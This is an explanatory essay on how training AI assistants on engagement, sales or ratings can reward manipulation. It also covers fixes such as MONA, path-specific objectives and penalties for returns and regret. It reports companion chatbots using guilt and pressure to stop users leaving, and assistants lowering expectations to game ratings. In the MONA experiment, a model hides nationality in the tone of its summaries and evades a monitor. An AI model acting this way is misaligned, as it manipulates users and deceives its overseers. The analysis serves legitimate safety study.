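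Their users were all simulated. Since then, OpenAI's sycophantic update and the repeated goodbyes of Meta's chatbot have both followed training on real users' reactions, which makes the general worry more concrete. Accounts of both cases describe changes in a model's general behaviour, so they don't show whether a deployed model would learn to target the few users who are susceptible.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

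*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. A language model chatted briefly with each app and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic to delay the user's exit. The sixth, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The study doesn't establish whether the five apps' models learned these tactics from engagement data.

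The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies, after which they could leave or carry on. In another, 1,137 different adults read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to leave the app |
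|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before they go | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that they are leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic increased immediate engagement, but enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three-quarters of participants said again that they were leaving, and each of those messages counted as engagement.

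Three of the tactics made people significantly more likely to say they would quit. Rewarding a model for messages would teach it all five tactics, but rewarding it for retention would discourage those three. The hook about one more thing, which was by far the most effective tactic, did not raise people's intention to quit. They recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but apparently didn't mind enough to want to quit.

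A later check can therefore expose crude pressure but miss subtler tactics. The evidence on whether users leave is limited, because De Freitas and colleagues asked people about their intentions after a single imagined exchange and did not track whether anyone quit. A tactic that seems harmless once might drive people away after a month of daily use.

### Whose later judgement?

Buyers answer a regret survey after any influence on them has taken effect. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse her later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, so she would report no regret in a survey.

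Their paper compares eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count, and finds a weakness in each. Five of them matter most for shopping advice:

| Whose judgement scores the advice | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's, at each moment | The assistant gains by making the user easier to please |
| The user's, at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the assistant gains from any influence the user ends up approving |
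| The user's, before any advice | The user can't change their mind, and may get something they no longer want |
| The one the user would have reached without the assistant | The assistant gets no credit for helping the user to judge better |
| Every judgement the user might come to hold, all of which must prefer the advice to no assistant | Often, only doing nothing passes |

This problem affects how user welfare is defined as well as how it is measured. A buyer's informed and considered judgement is a good standard when the buyer learns that the television isn't 8K, because the buyer's wishes haven't changed. It is less clear what the standard requires when the assistant has changed what the buyer wants. A shop could at least record each shopper's stated needs and budget before the assistant gives advice, and later ask whether the purchase fit them as well as whether the shopper is satisfied.

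### Scoring each step by a forecast

One proposal keeps the long view but takes it out of the training algorithm. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a model on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two approaches give a step credit as follows:

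ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + all later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's forecast of the step's later value

Under MONA, the blender's eventual rating doesn't affect the reward for the gloomy message. The overseer reads the message when the assistant writes it and judges whether it will help the customer. A message that merely makes a decent blender sound bad gets no reward, even if it would have raised the rating.

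Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on three artificial tasks, each of which rewarded a trick that took more than one step. In one, a language model from Google's Gemini family first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

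With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on the tone. The monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, the model was no longer rewarded for writing summaries that made the decision easier. It scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

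The protection failed when the forecast depended on outcomes. In one version, the researchers had a fixed copy of a model finish the task and used the result to score the first step. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues therefore criticise the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues used, and recommend judging a step by whether it looks useful before its outcome is known.

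Liang and colleagues argued the reverse, but in their experiment the person judging in advance was the shopper, who relied on the assistant's claims. An overseer with the product's specifications and return records would be much harder to fool. Even then, MONA doesn't protect against a trick that works in a single step, such as a false claim the overseer misses. The MONA paper acknowledges this and gives sycophancy as an example.

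The overseer also has to forecast how much the customer benefits, rather than the reward or rating, even though benefit is harder to check against data. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if traders in a prediction market scored the loan summaries, they might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward without reporting the trick. A shop might also train a second model to predict customer ratings and use it as the overseer. If that model is accurate, it will learn that gloomy messages raise ratings and give those messages high scores.

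MONA's main drawback is that the model can't learn a good strategy unless the overseer recognises it as good. An assistant trained on real outcomes might discover that some odd-sounding question prevents most bad purchases, but one trained with MONA would learn to ask it only if the overseer could see why it helped. The developer also has to decide how much counts as one step. If a whole conversation does, MONA doesn't prevent a trick that builds up over ten messages.

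The experiments involved no real customers. In early 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most such tricks.

### Leaving out gains made by changing the user

Another approach rewards the real outcome minus the part that came from influencing the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call something "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be, such as a person's preferences. They score an action by the outcome it would have produced if the delicate part had been what it would be after some default action.

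In the blender example, the delicate part is the customer's expectation, and the default is to recommend the ordinary blender and say nothing more. With that default, the customer would expect a 7, so the score uses 7 as the expectation in every case.

| What the assistant does | Quality | Actual expectation | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the ordinary blender | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
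| Recommends it, then sends the gloomy message | 7 | 5 | +2 | 0 |
| Recommends the better blender | 8 | 7 | +1 | +1 |

The gloomy message gets the higher ordinary score, but the better blender gets the higher path-specific score. With path-specific scoring, the assistant may still lower expectations as a side effect of something else, but doing so no longer raises its score.

To calculate the path-specific score, a shop needs to know what the customer would have expected after a message they never received. That requires a model of how messages change people, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't determine this beyond a single step. The penalty in the 2022 recommender study needs a similar estimate of how tastes would have developed. A recommender trained and tested there with simulated people still worked when the penalty relied on an estimated model of their behaviour.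 Farquhar and colleagues also tested the path-specific method in a simulation, using the news environment that Krueger's group had built.

Shopping advice poses a further problem because it consists mostly of changing what people believe. Suppose an advertisement has led the customer to expect a 9, and the assistant truthfully says that the blender is noisier than advertised. The customer now expects a 7 and is content instead of disappointed. The assistant gets no credit for this honest correction if the score leaves out all gains from changed expectations. An overseer under MONA could give credit for it if they knew how noisy the blender was.

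## Can a reward be corrected for returns and regret?

When a sale ends in a refund, the company can take back the credit it gave the assistant. Advertising platforms already let sellers make this kind of correction. It is harder to score an assistant fairly when it can change what its customers expect.

### Taking back credit for a sale

Sellers who advertise through Google can correct a conversion after reporting it. Google's *About conversion adjustments* describes two kinds of correction. Retracting a conversion removes it from the count and cuts its value to zero, which suits a fully returned order. Restating a conversion changes its value but not the count. Google's example is a customer who orders shoes in different sizes and sends back the ones that don't fit, a practice known as bracketing. The seller can lower the value of that sale without retracting it, so bracketing distorts the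 corrected conversion data less than it distorts a plain return rate.

To file a correction, the seller uploads a spreadsheet that identifies the order and gives the time of the change and any new value. Corrections also reach Google's automated bidding, which uses past conversions to decide how much to bid for an ad. But according to Google's *How to adjust your conversions*, the bidding system reads only corrections that arrive within seven days after Google first records the conversion. Sellers can correct their reports for up to 55 days. (That page states the limits generally, while the other mentions them only for hotel ads.)

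Seven days is short compared with most return windows. Suppose two ads had the same sales and returns as the invented assistants A and B. After a week, the bidding system would have subtracted only seven of B's 30 returns and about one of A's four, so it would count 93 sales for B and 79 for A. The seller's reports would eventually show 70 for B and 76 for A, but the bidding system would still treat B as the better ad.

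Businesses also take back commissions when customers return products. Amazon pays website owners who send it customers, and its *Why are there negative numbers in my Earnings Reports?* explains that returned or refunded products appear as negative earnings. *Adjust conversions*, a guide from the software vendor Zernio, says the affiliate network Impact also adjusts commissions when purchases are refunded. When OpenAI began letting shoppers buy products inside ChatGPT in 2025, it charged merchants a small fee for each purchase, which it would refund if the customer returned the product, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*.

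OpenAI's advertising tools seem to have no way to correct a reported sale after a return. OpenAI's *Supported Events* lists twelve standard events that a seller can report, from viewing a page to completing a purchase, and none is a return, refund or cancellation. OpenAI's *Conversions API*, the guide for reporting events from a seller's own computers, describes no way to withdraw or revise a sale. A seller could report refunds as a custom event, but campaigns can't optimise for custom events. So a returned order apparently still counts as a success in the system that picks the ads.

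### Sales that haven't settled yet

A company that wants to count returns can treat a recent sale as not yet final and estimate whether the buyer will return the product, rather than waiting a month for all the returns to come in.

Advertising researchers first used this approach for late purchases. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, studied purchases and other conversions that can come up to a month after an ad. Someone who hasn't bought after two days may still buy later, but waiting to be certain would make the predictions stale. Chapelle therefore added a second model that predicts the delay. The system treats users who have gone longer than the predicted delay without buying as non-buyers, and leaves users out of the training data if it is too early to tell. In a data set from the advertising company Criteo, 59% of conversions came on the first day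 and the rest were spread over a long period, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022).

The same idea works for returns. If past returns arrived evenly over 30 days, a company can expect 47% of new returns to arrive by day 14. Customers have returned 14 of B's 100 sales by then, so the company divides 14 by 0.47 and expects 30 returns in all. It expects 4 for A. On day 14, it can then put A ahead by 76 kept sales to 70. If it subtracted only the returns so far, B would stay ahead until day 23.

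This estimate assumes that returns keep arriving at the usual pace. Suppose B persuaded unhappy customers to give the product another week or two, so that only 7 had returned it by day 14. The company would then expect 15 returns in all and put B ahead by 85 to 76.

Alibaba, the Chinese company that owns Taobao, has used predictions of refunds to recommend products. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Entire Space Cascade Delayed Feedback Modeling for Effective Conversion Rate Prediction*, estimate how likely a user who clicks on a product is to buy it and keep it:

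chance of a kept purchase = chance of buying × (1 − chance of a refund after buying)

In 11 days of records from an Alibaba recommender, customers got refunds on 0.61 million of 3.75 million purchases (16%) within three days. In a seven-day live test, a new method for predicting unrefunded purchases raised the rate of those purchases by 5.21%. The model it replaced predicted the same outcome, but in a single step and without using the most recent clicks. The gain therefore shows the value of handling delays well, not how much a company would gain by switching from counting all sales to counting only unrefunded ones.

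*Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Taobao data to test a newer method that learns continuously. The method waits 15 minutes after a purchase for a refund. If none comes, it records the purchase as kept, and if a refund comes later, it adds a second record showing the refund. It then reweights the records to correct for the early mistakes and the duplicates.

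Suppose that 20 of 100 buyers will get a refund, half of them within 15 minutes. The system first records 10 refunds and 90 kept purchases, then adds the 10 late refunds as new records. Refunds are now 20 of 110 records, or 18% instead of the true 20%. The method corrects this by weighting each refund record by 1.10 and each "kept" record by 0.98.

Luo and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a click that led to a kept purchase above one that didn't.

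| Model | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Never updated | 73.5% |
| Updated daily, after waiting for every outcome | 74.8% |
| Updated continuously, with corrections | 75.9% |
| Given every outcome without delay | 76.4% |

The differences are small, but learning from unsettled sales and correcting the mistakes worked better than waiting.

Both Alibaba studies mainly count refunds within three days, though Luo and colleagues also tried five and seven. Many buyers won't have used the product by then, so these refunds probably reflect second thoughts more than disappointment. These recommenders only choose which products to show, so they can't talk an unhappy customer out of asking for a refund.

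### Putting returns and regret in the reward

A developer could build the same correction into an assistant's training reward:

reward = purchases − *w* × returns − *v* × regretted purchases

The weights *w* and *v* set the penalty for each return and each regret. Here, a purchase counts as regretted only if the buyer kept it but said in a survey that they would undo it, so no purchase is penalized twice.

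B has 20 more sales than A but 26 more returns, so A scores higher than B once *w* exceeds 20/26, or about 0.77. Cancelling returned sales (*w* = 1) is therefore enough to put A ahead.

Assistant C is harder to correct for, because no penalty on returns alone can put A ahead of both C and an assistant that sells nothing. C steers people towards goods that are difficult to send back, so it has 20 more sales than A but only one more return. A overtakes C only if *w* exceeds 20. At a weight of 20, A's four returns already cancel out all 80 of its sales, so any higher weight gives both A and C a negative score, which is worse than selling nothing.

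| | A | B | C | Sells nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 80 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Returns | 4 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Kept but regretted | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Reward with *w* = 0, *v* = 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Reward with *w* = 1, *v* = 0 | 76 | 70 | 95 | 0 |
| Reward with *w* = 25, *v* = 0 | −20 | −650 | −25 | 0 |
| Reward with *w* = 1, *v* = 1 | 76 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

A penalty can account only for harm that someone records. The result changes in the last row because the survey identifies the 25 people who are stuck with something they don't want.

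That row assumes every buyer answers. If 10% of satisfied buyers answered but only 5% of unhappy ones did, the company would estimate that C's customers regretted about 14 of the purchases they kept, not 25. C would then score higher than A, 81 to 76. Training would also reinforce anything the assistant did that made unhappy customers less likely to answer.

### Who chooses the weights?

With a weight of 1, a returned or regretted purchase scores the same as no sale, though the buyer may be worse off than if they had bought nothing. Suppose a good purchase leaves a buyer $10 better off, a return costs them $5 in time and postage, and keeping an unwanted product costs them $30. If one point stands for $10, a returned purchase should score −0.5 in total and a regretted one −3. The purchase itself earns one point, so the weight on returns, *w*, should be 1.5 and the weight on regret, *v*, should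 be 4.

The weights also determine how cautious the assistant becomes. In the earlier jacket example, the informing assistant sold to 90 people the jacket suited and 25 it didn't, while the timid one sold to 45 and 5. If the unsuited buyers all keep the jacket and regret it, the informing assistant scores higher when *v* is below 3.25. At 4, the timid one scores higher. If the dollar figures are right, that is the better result for shoppers overall, even though 45 fewer people get a jacket that suits them.

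A company that looked only at its own accounts would probably choose different weights. A shop pays to process returns, but the buyer bears most of the cost of keeping an unwanted product. The shop therefore has a financial reason to set *w* high and *v* low, which favours C. Even a company that put its customers first would struggle to find one figure for all of them, because a $30 loss that one buyer barely notices may leave another short of money for groceries. Publishing the weights would at least let customers and regulators challenge them.

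### A penalty or a ceiling?

A company could limit the rate of regret instead of penalizing each regretted purchase. It might train the assistant to sell as much as possible, as long as no more than 10% of buyers regret their purchase.

With a penalty, enough extra sales can make up for any amount of regret. If an assistant sold 200 items and buyers kept but regretted 100 of them, it would score 100 with both weights at 1, above A's 76, whereas a 10% ceiling would rule it out.

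But a ceiling doesn't reward an assistant for staying well below it. None of A's 80 buyers kept a purchase they regretted, but under a 10% ceiling, training could raise that number to eight in order to win a few more sales. An assistant can also dilute its regret rate by selling more products that people rarely regret. If it sold 100 packs of batteries that nobody regretted, on top of A's 80 sales, the ceiling would allow 18 regretted purchases instead of 8. Separate ceilings for different kinds of product would make this harder. A ceiling on returns would also do nothing about C, whose 5% return rate is the same as A's.

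In training, the two approaches can work in much the same way. A common way to enforce a limit is to raise the penalty while the measured rate is too high and lower it afterwards. If regret takes a month to show up, the penalty will be based on how the model behaved a month earlier.

The best approach is probably to train with a penalty and use a ceiling as a condition for launch, because a penalty keeps rewarding improvement and a ceiling is easier to explain and check. Customers can understand a promise that no more than one buyer in ten will regret a purchase, but *v* = 4 would mean little to them.

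### When profit protects the customer

A company might see no need for penalties because unhappy customers already cost it money. Lifetime value, the profit a company expects from a customer over the whole relationship, falls if the customer is likely to leave. Google suggests that advertisers adjust the value of a conversion as they learn more about what a customer is worth.

A company that maximises lifetime value gains from a pushy sale if:

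profit on the sale > rise in the chance of losing the customer × later profit expected from that customer

The figures below are invented.

| Customer | Profit on the pushy sale | Later profit at stake | Rise in chance of leaving | Expected loss | Does pushing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys groceries every week | $2 | $200 | 5 points | $10 | No |
| Buys a mattress | $100 | $50 | 5 points | $2.50 | Yes |
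| Buys groceries but blames the brand, not the assistant | $2 | $200 | 0.5 points | $1 | Yes |
| Buys groceries but has no good alternative | $2 | $200 | 0.5 points | $1 | Yes |

Lifetime value therefore tracks user welfare best when people buy often, blame the assistant for bad advice and can easily switch to another. People use search engines often and can switch easily, which may help explain why Google found that showing fewer mobile ads was good for its business too. A bad purchase from one eBay seller made buyers less likely to return to eBay at all. StubHub's customers, by contrast, spent more when they saw the fee late, and were not detectably more likely to leave.

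The company behind the assistant may also leave the losses to the merchant. Suppose the company earns a $5 commission on each order and gives it back if the customer returns the product. Each return costs the merchant $15 in shipping and damaged stock. If customers return 30% of the orders that the assistant pushes them into, the company still earns $3.50 per order on average, while returns cost the merchant $4.50. Reversing the commission cancels the reward for a returned sale but does not make the company pay for the harm. When advertisers pay by the click, the platform keeps its money even if the customer returns the product, though advertisers may later lower their bids.

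### Keeping purchase data out of training

A developer could avoid these problems by not training the assistant on purchases at all. OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers is consistent with this approach. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* adds that, by default, ChatGPT can't see the ads that appear with its answers. Taobao similarly keeps sales out of the reward for its conversational shopping agent, which it trains on the judged quality of the agent's answers.

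OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't train ChatGPT's answers on sales comes from its public advertising principles, not from its contract with advertisers, which is less restrictive. OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* (2026) allow it to use advertisers' purchase data for the "development, provision, and improvement" of its products and services. The terms neither mention training the chat model nor rule it out. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), OpenAI's US privacy policy of 30 April gives the narrower example of measuring and improving the effectiveness of ads.

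Users can't check whether answers favour a product because, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, they would need access to the training data or the fine-tuning process. Outside researchers could partly test this by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts to advertise, and comparing the results with those for brands that don't advertise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22% in how often ChatGPT recommends the brand, they would need about 6,500 answers from each period, which a computer could easily collect.

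However, a model trained on sales might push every brand harder without favouring any of them. To detect that, researchers would need to compare two versions that differed only in whether OpenAI had trained them on sales, and only OpenAI could supply those. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check directly which data each training run used and what each reward measured.

The audit should also cover launch decisions. If a team trains five versions of an assistant without any purchase data, then launches the one that brings in the most advertising revenue, sales will still have shaped the assistant.

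A complete ban on purchase data would also deprive users of useful information. Returns data can show that a boot runs small or that a blender's motor tends to fail within a month. A company can give the assistant these facts without using them as a reward. If the assistant looks up a boot and finds that 30% of buyers returned it, mostly because it was too small, it can advise the shopper to order a larger size. Because the assistant isn't rewarded for the sale, training doesn't encourage it to hide the figure.

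Evidence about the assistant's own advice, such as which questions prevent bad purchases, is harder to replace. A company could recover some of it by using returns and surveys to compare finished versions of the assistant. It could also train on penalties for returns and regret while giving no credit for sales. Those penalties alone would favour an assistant that never recommended anything, so the company would still need a positive reward, such as an expert's judgement of how well each answer served the shopper, including when the best advice was not to buy.
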